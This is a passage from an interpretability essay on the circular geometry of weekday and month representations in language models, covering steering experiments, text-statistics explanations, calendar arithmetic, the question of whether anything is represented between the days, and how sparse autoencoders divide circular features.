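Wurgaft and colleagues next steered the model from one day to another in 50 small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The researchers also measured the outputs' total deviation from the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays it was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 on the straight line, and for months it was 0.36 and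 1.09.

Part of this result also follows from how the curve was drawn. A curve from Monday to Thursday that goes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday will produce those answers on the way, even if the model has seven unrelated states. A reverse experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers chose a path through the outputs and searched by computer for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the first curve. The activations they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. But the chosen outputs still passed through the intermediate days, so one would expect the activations to pass near those days' centroids.

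The experiment also used layer 28 of the model's 32 layers, and the answers to its questions were days. The curve at that layer may therefore be an arrangement of possible answers. Wurgaft and colleagues leave for future work the steering of quantities that a model uses to work out some other answer.

### A shape inherited from word statistics

Two studies from 2026 trace the circle to patterns in text that involve no arithmetic and no reasoning about time. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other. For months, this depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February occur together about as much more often than chance as July and August do. If this holds exactly, one can calculate the vectors that a simple word-embedding model learns. Apart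 from a constant factor, the vector for month $j$ is

$$\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\frac{4\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\frac{4\pi j}{12},\ \ldots\right),$$

where each $\lambda$ depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval. The first pair of coordinates is a circle. The later pairs go round two or more times a year and bend the loop out of its plane, which might explain the third dimension in language models. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia match the prediction closely.

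Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used even less information in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded only which of 10,000 common words occurred in each stretch of Wikipedia text, and trained a small network to compress each record into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. The months again formed a circle, with words such as "Christmas" next to the months in which they are most common. This arrangement helps with compression because a text that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". In a test with twelve artificial features, the circle disappeared once the network had enough room to store each feature separately.

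The objection is that the circle may then be a by-product of compression, with no more reason to think it represents position in the year than to think any other pattern of association does. GPT-2 fits this description quite well, at least for calendar arithmetic. Marc Artiga's point about the layout of the visual cortex also applies here.

One reply is that the origin of a state doesn't determine what it represents, and that the interventions on Mistral and Llama show that these models use the position of a day. A second reply is that the circle reflects more than which month names people mention together. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often many words occur. The months keep their places because each has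 its own relation to words for weather, holidays and sports. The circle therefore reflects a dimension of the world that influences what people write, and that dimension is a determinable with the months among its values.

This second reply is more convincing for months, the main cyclic example in both studies, than for weekdays, because fewer words depend on the day of the week than on the season. Experiments would need to test whether the circle of days remains after the same treatment.

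Wurgaft and colleagues add a case that word statistics from training cannot explain. They assigned arbitrary words to positions on a five-by-five grid, then gave a model long sequences of those words produced by a random walk on the grid. The model's activations for the words took on the layout of the grid, which was not present in the training text. A network can thus build such an arrangement from the prompt, but this does not show that the weekday circle has the same source.

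### Whether the model calculates with the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotation around a circle. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same few neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. With a circle of weekdays, the model could instead add three days by rotating the starting day's point by three sevenths of a turn. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use circular representations.

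As evidence, they took the part of the layer 18 activations that carries the sum in a prompt about months and put it into an addition prompt. The model then gave the sum (14, for example) or the sum plus 100 in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never named a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, which would be impossible if the transferred part held only a point on the circle of months, because both sums fall on September.

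The location of the circle also suggests that the model does not add by rotating it. Feucht and colleagues could find the circle at the token for the starting day or month throughout the model. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. Most of the model's errors within one cycle also came from questions whose answer lies past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December, which would be no harder for a rotation.

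This is consistent with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day before the model used it, in Mistral 7B and the older Llama 3 8B, and showed that the answer depends on the circle's angle, but not that the model reaches the answer by rotation. They also found a circle for the answer in a late layer of Mistral, after subtracting the parts of the activation that the starting day and the interval could explain. In both studies, then, the circle represents the starting day and the answer, and in Llama 3.1 the step between them uses numbers.

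Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, in one model. They did not test how the model works out how many days separate Tuesday from Friday, or which of two days is closer to Sunday. A model might answer such questions by comparing positions on the circle. They also did not determine how the model gets from 14 to February.

### Being a day and being Tuesday

The definition from Engels and colleagues has two parts that match a determinable and its determinates. Whether the feature is active corresponds to whether the input concerns a day of the week, and its position corresponds to which day. Prieto and colleagues distinguish between "presence-coding" and "value-coding" features, which seems to match this two-part reading.

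The definition alone doesn't establish the two-part reading. A feature in this sense is a function that researchers write down, and it is active on an input if the function is defined for that input. One could describe a thermometer by a function that is active whenever there is liquid in the tube, but that wouldn't show that the presence of liquid represents temperature as such. The two-part reading requires the activation vector to have a property that goes with the feature being active and that later layers respond to.

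The cone's axis is a candidate for the component that marks the topic as a day. The vectors for all seven days share this direction, and the angle around it distinguishes one day from another. Arthur Prior, who thought that red and blue have something in common as colours, would probably have welcomed a component common to all the days. However, none of the interventions changed the position along the axis while keeping the angle fixed. In the experiments on the circle, the researchers filled in the rest of the activation with an average over prompts that all concerned days, or all concerned months. Any component that marks the topic as a day would have survived in that average. The experiments therefore show that the angle can determine which day is represented when the rest of the activation may already indicate that it is a day.

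Wurgaft and colleagues come closest to the whole-dimension reading. They propose that the proper units for explaining a network's behaviour are coordinates along its manifolds, and a coordinate is a variable that ranges over the whole week. Their steering results fit this proposal, but they would also fit seven separate states that the researchers connected with a line. A rotation that worked for every day would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have used the whole arrangement. Researchers have traced the addition in detail in only one model, and they found no such rotation there.

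For that model, the point-by-point reading accounts for the arithmetic quite well. To turn August into 8, later layers need to tell the twelve months apart, and a separate detector for each month could do this however the months were arranged. The order of the months would then explain how the network came to store them compactly, and perhaps why it confuses neighbouring months, but it would not be part of what any activation represents. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) defends a similar view of the weekdays. It accepts that the circular geometry is real, but presents evidence that the regions between the seven days do not represent anything between one day and the next.

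## Is anything represented between the weekdays?

A curve drawn through the points for the seven weekdays also contains the points between them. If the days form a ring, the arc from Tuesday to Wednesday should also represent something, such as late on Tuesday or uncertainty between the two days. Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim call this the *continuous manifold assumption*, that is, the assumption that points throughout a manifold correspond to meaningful values of whatever it represents. They tested it in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) and concluded that language models represent the weekdays as seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

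### Seven points and a curve

Researchers draw the ring by fitting a curve through the average activations for the seven days. Infinitely many closed curves pass through those seven points, so the curve's shape between them comes from the fitting method, not the model. *Manifold Steering*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, describes the model's answers as seven clusters in a rough circle with a path fitted to them.

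Theories of manifolds do not settle whether anything is represented between the weekdays. Modell and colleagues' theory yields a loop only if the values are moments in a continuous week, which is the point at issue. Karkada and colleagues' calculation produces a circle from any set of words spaced evenly around a cycle, whether or not there are words in between. Even if the circle of months reflects the time of year, which is continuous, a model could learn from that variable and still have only twelve states.

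Gupta and colleagues ask for evidence both that activations fall on the arcs when the model processes ordinary inputs and that those activations affect later layers as an intermediate value would.

### Early and late in the day

Engels and colleagues had already looked for intermediate values. In their sparse autoencoder data, the days were at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the seven days. The "very early" phrases were shifted towards the previous day, and the "very late" phrases towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

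We would expect this pattern if the angle represented a moment in the week. But Engels and colleagues did not compare these phrases with phrases unrelated to time, or test whether the model uses the shifts.

Gupta and colleagues did both in Llama 3.1 8B. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]". Early times again moved each day towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but by at most 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle represented time evenly, with each day's own point at noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees from that point. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the days about as far as the phrases about time did.

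Llama does represent the hour, but mostly outside the plane of the days, which contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation among the average activations for different hours. To find out which part the model uses, Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and computed the average hour that the model predicted. Moving the activation for the day along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it by the same amount off the ring, in a direction that separates late phrases from early ones, made the predicted hour up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A random direction had almost no effect.

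So Llama probably represents midnight on Tuesday by combining a day with an hour, as a watch does with a day window and hands. In some mechanical watches the day disc starts to turn well before midnight, but nobody reads the time from it. Llama may likewise not use the small shifts around the ring to represent the time.

### Monday or Wednesday

Models can represent uncertainty by position in activation space, so the arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The sentences had five levels of confidence, ranging from always on one day and never on the other to the reverse. They recorded the activation at the full stop in layer 28.

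Suppose that the model represented an even split by averaging the vectors for the two days. On a flat ring of radius 1, the average for days $k$ apart would lie at the angle halfway between them, at a distance from the centre of

$$r = \cos\frac{\pi k}{7},$$

which is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart.

For days two or three apart, the activations formed two groups, each close to the line from the centre through one of the two days, rather than lying at the halfway angle. Gupta and colleagues call these lines spokes. As the wording became more evenly balanced between the two days, the activations moved inwards along the spokes. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. The model seems to represent mainly one of the two days, and to represent it less strongly when the sentence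 is less definite. The result held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages.

This is good evidence about how the model represents this kind of uncertainty, but weaker evidence that the arcs are empty. Tuesday is halfway between Monday and Wednesday on the ring, so even a model with a continuous ring would have a reason not to put "Monday or Wednesday" there. Neighbouring days are the fairest test because the arc between them contains no other day. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that, for those pairs, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

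### Day names in ordinary text

Testing two candidates leaves open whether the arcs represent something else. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended with the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the days at layer 28 and the rest to see where activations fell in it.

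The arcs between the days looked empty only after correcting for the preceding words. Before the correction, activations for the same day were scattered around their average by about 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days in the same direction. To remove the shift, Gupta and colleagues replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven distinct clusters.

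Subtracting the average would not have hidden movement around the ring. If a story about a late party had moved each weekday's point slightly towards the next day's, the seven points would have rotated around their average without changing it.

The excerpts limit the search more. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at a day's name depends only on that name and the words before it. In "Tuesday night", "night" comes too late to affect the activation for "Tuesday". Every excerpt also ended with one of the seven names, which excludes "weekend". That word is probably the best candidate for something represented on an arc, since its representation lies between those of Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, but its meaning is less specific than theirs, not intermediate between them.

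### Steps around the ring

The remaining test concerns what later layers do with points on the arcs. Gupta and colleagues took neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and replaced the activation $a$ at the day's name, at layer 2, with

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c,$$

where $c$ is the average activation for that day and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the ring. They moved $u$ around the ring in equal steps and measured the changes in the output and in the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. Both changed little near each day and quickly on the arcs, so the response rose in seven steps.

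Gupta and colleagues avoided questions about dates in the main test because such questions push the model to answer with one of seven words, and that alone could produce steps. Day names had 74 per cent of the next-token probability after the arithmetic questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues, but only 2 per cent after the neutral sentences. The steps also appeared with the arithmetic questions when Gupta and colleagues steered the day's name at layer 2.

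Steering at layer 28 produced much smoother changes, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a change there affects the output fairly directly. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can enlarge some differences and suppress others. A smooth response close to the output is therefore poor evidence that the model had a continuous representation in earlier layers.

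Gupta and colleagues also computed the Jacobian $J$, which gives how fast each number in the layer 28 activation changes with each number in the layer 2 activation. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures sensitivity to changes in all directions together. This sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day, and the regions of low sensitivity continued outwards along the spokes. The table below gives the sensitivity on the arcs divided by the sensitivity at the days.

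| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Steering also changes the scores for the day names, which might explain the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues excluded 14 tokens for day names from the output, the effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the pattern too.

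Inferring discrete states from low sensitivity relies on earlier work. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions of activation space, or plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output, while at the boundaries the output is highly sensitive. These regions become more defined as training progresses. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found plateaus around real activations but not around artificial ones assembled from SAE latents. If only states that normally occur have plateaus, the days are normal states and the arcs between them are not.

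That condition is uncertain. Artificial activations could behave like real ones in another sensitivity test in the same study. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, proposed a mechanism for where plateaus emerge, but Gupta and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish what causes them and whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal states.

The table also suggests another explanation. The contrast is large only along the ring, the direction that leads from one day towards another. Later layers may sort activations by day, so that crossing the border between Tuesday and Wednesday matters much more than other changes. Human listeners similarly sort sounds into /da/ and /ta/, although the delay that distinguishes the two is continuous. So the steps show that the model uses the ring to distinguish categories, but they would appear even if some normal activations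 fell on the arcs.

The choice of layer 2 also favours seven clusters, because each day's name is a single token in these models and the network has hardly processed it by then. If changes at a middle layer, where context has had more influence, also produced steps, that would be more informative about whether the model ever forms intermediate states.

### What an empty arc would mean

Suppose the arcs between the days are empty. The representation of the seven days could still be analog, because analog representation doesn't require continuity, as a ticking second hand shows. But if someone holds the hand halfway between two marks, it doesn't represent half a second, because the hand never stops there on its own and nobody has a rule for reading that position. Similarly, an experimenter can put an activation on an arc without making it represent anything between two days.

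A point near Tuesday on the arc might instead represent Tuesday, since later layers treat it almost the same way they treat Tuesday's own point. This is plausible if a state's content depends on its effects. If content depends on what normally causes a state, the point has no content, because nothing normally causes it. The point doesn't represent a value between Tuesday and Wednesday on either view.

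Empty arcs count against the idea that the ring represents time as it passes through the week. They are weaker evidence for the point-by-point reading, on which only individual points have content. The day of the week is a discrete determinable, so even an ideal representation of it would leave the arcs empty. The experiments therefore do more to identify which dimension the ring might represent (the day of the week, not time) than to show whether it represents a dimension at all.

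That depends more on whether the model uses the order of the days. So does whether the seven states are analog, at least for Lee, Myers and Rabin, who require a rule that uses the relations among the states. A model with seven separate detectors would also respond in steps, even if the days were in a random order around the ring.

Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven, and they leave colour for later work. Months would also be a useful comparison, because a text can name dates between mid-January and mid-February. Modell and colleagues found that the dates of the year form a loop in a text-embedding model. Empty stretches between months would be more surprising than empty stretches between weekdays.

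### The centre of the ring

The centre of the ring might represent "some weekday or other", as for the committee that always meets on the same unnamed day, or no day at all. These look the same in a plot of the ring, which shows only the plane in which the days differ. The vectors for the seven days may also share a component outside that plane. An activation at the centre might mean "some day" if it has this component and "no day" if it doesn't.

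The uncertainty experiments fit the idea that activations move towards the centre as the model commits less to a particular day. But activations also do this when the day is no longer the topic. In the FineWeb excerpts, the seven clusters shrank to about a tenth of their original radius at tokens after the day's name. Distance from the centre therefore does not show whether the model still represents a day.

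There is some evidence that the vectors for the weekdays share a component. In a discussion of *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and others, the team reported that a sparse autoencoder with 768 latents, trained on GPT-2, had a single latent for weekdays. One with 49,152 latents had separate latents for individual days, and the direction of the general latent was close to the average of their directions. This was an informal preview of unfinished work, but we would expect this result if the vectors for the days had a large component in common.

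The statistics of text would produce such a component without any further mechanism. Let $C_k$ measure how much more often than chance two days $k$ apart in the week occur near each other in text, and suppose that it depends only on $k$. In the word-embedding model analysed by Karkada and colleagues, if the vectors have enough dimensions, the average $\mu$ of the seven day vectors then has a squared length of

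$$\|\mu\|^2 = \frac{C_0 + 2C_1 + 2C_2 + 2C_3}{7}.$$

This is greater than zero whenever day names, on the whole, occur together more often than chance. Karkada and colleagues subtract the average before they describe the circle, so their formula for the circle doesn't include the shared component.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, make a similar argument about general and specific concepts. Park and colleagues had proposed that the vector for "bird" consists of a component for "animal" and a perpendicular one that distinguishes birds from other animals. If so, steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without making it less likely to be an animal. Nava and Wyart show that word statistics alone produce roughly this geometry, first in simple word embeddings and then in the output vectors of Gemma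 2B, a small language model. They conclude that the geometry need not reflect a special mechanism for hierarchies.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the same pattern for pairs such as "dog" and "mammal". The vectors for the specific and the general concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, and their difference was roughly perpendicular to the general vector. A cone of weekdays, with the shared component as its axis, would have this shape. But the right angle is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows automatically if the general vector is the average of several specific ones and is equally similar to all of them.

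The shared component may well mark the topic as a day of the week, as the two-part reading requires. It cannot by itself mean that the day is unspecified, because it is also present when the day is Tuesday. Representing "some weekday or other" would require the shared component without a component for any particular day.

*Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (2018) suggests another way to interpret such a point. If the vectors for several fruits are the corners of a solid shape, each point inside represents "some imaginable fruit". This is reasonable for fruit, since one can imagine something between a plum and a peach. But a fruit with average properties is still a specific kind of fruit, while "some fruit or other" leaves the kind open. There is no average weekday to imagine, so the centre of the weekday vectors would have to represent an unspecified day or nothing.

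There is little evidence that states near the centre represent an unspecified day. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered in straight lines through the inside of their manifolds, near the middle of the path unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any relevant answer. A state that represented some weekday or other should instead spread the probability over the days. Gupta and colleagues' sensitivity map also included the centre, and they reported minima only at the seven days.

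However, the map started from sentences that named a day. A model would be more likely to represent an unspecified day at other words, such as "the same day every week" in a sentence about a committee's meetings. One could compare activations there with those from sentences that name a day and sentences unrelated to days. If activations from the committee sentences had the shared component but no particular angle, and those from the unrelated sentences had neither, the model would at least distinguish "some day" from "no day". Removing the shared component should then make the model worse at inferring that the committee's next two meetings fall on the same day of the week.

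## A toy circle divided by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder trained on a model's activations might well have one latent for each day of the week. This would be poor evidence that the model treats the days as seven separate states, because a sparse autoencoder also divides a circle with no gaps, and a larger autoencoder divides the same circle more finely. To interpret the latents, we need to know which divisions come from the activations and which come from the autoencoder.

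### From one base64 latent to many

Researchers worried about this before they had trained the autoencoders that made feature splitting well known. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) asks how anyone could choose a dictionary large enough to find every feature without "splitting a true feature into many parts". In synthetic data, the best trade-off between accuracy and the amount of information needed to write down the result came when the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were true features. The researchers thought a similar effect in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

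Five months later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported feature splitting in a small one-layer language model. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same activations. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The next had three, and the largest had many more.

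One of the three latents responded mainly to letters in base64, another to digits, and the third to strings that the researchers decoded and found to be ordinary text. Two digits in a row form a single token, so a token with only one digit is never followed by another digit. The digit latent therefore raises the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letter latent does.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. But they also considered that some features might be manifolds, and that some manifolds cannot be uniquely described by finitely many one-dimensional features. They suggested this might be why features kept splitting. If they were right, splitting a manifold further would not bring us closer to a final list of features.

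### Why narrow latents cost less

As with the weekday circle, latents along two perpendicular axes can rebuild every point exactly, but almost every point needs two active latents. This arrangement takes four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, because latents cannot have negative activations. The autoencoder could instead spread its latents around the circle and rebuild each point using only the nearest one.

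The following arithmetic is a worked example made for this discussion, not a published result. Suppose that the points are uniformly distributed on a circle of radius 1 and that $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions. Each latent covers an arc that extends $a = \pi/n$ to either side of its direction. Projecting a point at angle $\theta$ from that direction gives an activation of $\cos\theta$ and leaves an error of length $|\sin\theta|$. The mean squared error is therefore

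$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\sin 2a}{4a}.$$

When $n$ is large, this is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

We can also reconstruct each point from its two nearest latents, which makes the error zero. The usual L1 penalty then penalizes the sum of their activations. Averaged over the circle, the smallest possible sum is $\tan(a)/a$.

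| Latents | Mean squared error with one active latent | Average sum of activations with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 1.073 |
| 14 | 0.017 | 1.017 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

Extra latents reduce the error when only one latent can be active and the penalty when two can be. The sum of the activations can never fall below 1, the length of the vector, so the reduction in the penalty is modest. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum, going from 4 latents to 24 lowers it from 0.127 to 0.101.

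*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives more general versions of both results. An L1 penalty favours adding directions even when the dictionary already has enough to span the feature. An autoencoder must also split the feature if it has to keep its error low with fewer active latents than the feature has dimensions, and the simplest example is a circle with one active latent.

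In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) mixed 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained autoencoders with various limits on how many latents could be active at once. Small groups of latents spanned whole manifolds best when the limit was about four. With lower limits, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups of latents, and with higher limits, many redundant latents were active at each point.

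Dividing the circle also changes how the autoencoder records a position. With 24 latents and one active at a time, every activation is between 0.991 and 1, and points equally far to either side of a latent's direction produce the same activation. Nearly all the information about position is in which latent is active. The reconstructed points form 24 separate clusters, so someone looking only at the autoencoder's output might mistake the continuous circle for 24 discrete states.

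### How many latents a circle can absorb

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent responded to its own arc, and the total loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. Covering a manifold with latents that each respond to one part of it is called tiling. They were concerned that an autoencoder might use so many latents to tile a common manifold that it would fail to find rarer features.

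They studied this with a simplified model in which every latent serves only one feature and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on inputs that contain the feature and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. A feature that is merely present or absent needs only one latent. If all features were like this, the best dictionary would contain one latent for each of the $N$ most common features.

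A manifold can go on using latents after its first. Michaud and colleagues assume that features become rarer according to $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each manifold falls according to $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. When $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the next undiscovered feature soon becomes so rare that dividing a common manifold yet again saves more. The number of features found then grows only as

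$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. In a simulation in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, an autoencoder with 100 million latents used about 97 per cent of them on the manifold and found 3 million features.

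The result changed when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues sampled points at distances between 0.5 and 2, and the autoencoders stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, which for a circle means four latents pointing right, left, up and down. This counts against the pessimistic scenario, because real features also vary in intensity. For instance, the weekday activations that Engels and colleagues studied formed something closer to a cone than a flat ring.

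Michaud and colleagues do not explain in detail why the tiling stops, but a likely reason is the way the encoder selects latents. In the designs they tested, a latent becomes active when a weighted sum of the input exceeds a threshold, and no single threshold makes it active on only a narrow arc at every radius. Suppose a latent is active when a point's projection on its direction exceeds 0.9. At radius 1, it is active within about 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2, it is active within about 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active.

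If this explanation is right, the result may not hold for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. With encoder directions of equal length and no thresholds, the latent nearest in angle to the input is the most active at every radius. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar contrast when they mapped which latent was most active around the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. TopK autoencoders tended to divide the space by angle, while those with an L1 penalty divided it along straight lines.

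### Evidence from trained autoencoders

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds absorb most of the latents in real sparse autoencoders, because nobody knows the true $\alpha$ or $\beta$. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, which is low enough for this to happen at many values of $\alpha$. Varying the radius removed the slow decline in loss.

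To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two published autoencoders by how often each was active. The frequencies fell with rank as power laws with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, which they took to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so at face value these figures would make $\alpha$ negative, which it can't be in their model. The ranking is also a weak guide to the features because tiling would distort it by replacing one common feature with many less common latents.

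Another approach is to look for crowded latents. On a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with neighbours this close. In the one autoencoder they examined in detail, the close neighbour was never active. An autoencoder for a vision model had more close pairs, though some may have been duplicates. The check is less sensitive for manifolds with many dimensions, which have room for more latents before neighbours get this close.

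Larger dictionaries also capture new information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had in a coarser form. Others improved it by adding information the smaller autoencoder lacked. So at the sizes they studied, not all the extra latents went into finer divisions. But this would also be true in the pessimistic regime, where the number of features found still grows, but more slowly than the dictionary.

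We cannot tell from the overall loss which regime an autoencoder is in, because in the model the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ or $N^{-\beta}$, whichever is slower. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) provides some indirect evidence that geometry matters. Across 844 autoencoders for two Gemma models, the curvature and dimension of a layer's activations predicted how quickly error fell with dictionary size, and did so better than the layer's depth. In a separate experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds, dimension mainly governed how quickly error fell, and curvature mainly governed how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. Neither experiment measured how many latents any one manifold received.

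### Are the cuts arbitrary?

If we rotate all the latents in the worked example by the same angle, the mean squared error and the average sum of activations stay the same. The boundaries between the arcs can therefore be anywhere on the circle. Their number depends on how many latents the autoencoder has, how it penalises activity and what other features it has to represent. Neither the number of boundaries nor their position reflects a division in the data.

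Autoencoders with different random starting points should then cut the same manifold differently, which Bhalla and colleagues offer as one explanation of why learned dictionaries are unstable. Similarly, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that failed to reappear across training runs were concentrated in reproducible subspaces. In a synthetic example, different runs recovered the same subspace but filled it with different latents. In real models, however, each unstable latent had little effect on its own on what the model did, so these latents may not be typical of those on important manifolds.

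Replacing single latents with multi-dimensional units does not always prevent splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* applies its penalty to groups of latents, which removes the incentive to divide a feature that fits within one group. But *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that some synthetic manifolds still split between two blocks, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 blocks. The two blocks described perpendicular directions of variation, whereas narrow latents take different regions of the manifold. Some manifolds split in one training run but not in another.

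The rotation argument requires the points to be evenly distributed. Suppose instead that they form seven tight clumps at equal intervals around the circle. Seven latents pointing at the clumps reconstruct the data with almost no error, so an eighth would improve very little. If we rotate the seven latents by half a step, each clump lies midway between two of them and the mean squared error rises to $\sin^2(\pi/7)$, or about 0.188. The data therefore determine the number of cuts and roughly where they go. If the arcs between the weekdays are empty, seven latents for the days would be a natural result.

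Even a slight unevenness in the data is enough to favour one position for the cuts. Suppose the density of points varies smoothly around the circle, from 10 per cent above average at seven places to 10 per cent below average halfway between them. As we turn seven latents around the circle, the error varies from 0.061 to 0.068, so there is a best position even though the data have no gaps. A non-arbitrary boundary therefore need not separate two kinds of thing, because it may only reflect which values are common. For example, an autoencoder trained on text that mentions recent years more often can reduce its error by giving those years narrower latents, but this does not divide history into natural periods.

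Clumps in the data do not determine every division either. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes data drawn from two Gaussian clumps, each spread equally in all directions. With enough latents, a suitable random arrangement achieves a lower loss than the two latents we might expect to be ideal, regardless of the weight of the L1 penalty or the amount of data. The data divides naturally into the two clumps, but the variation within each clump can be divided further.

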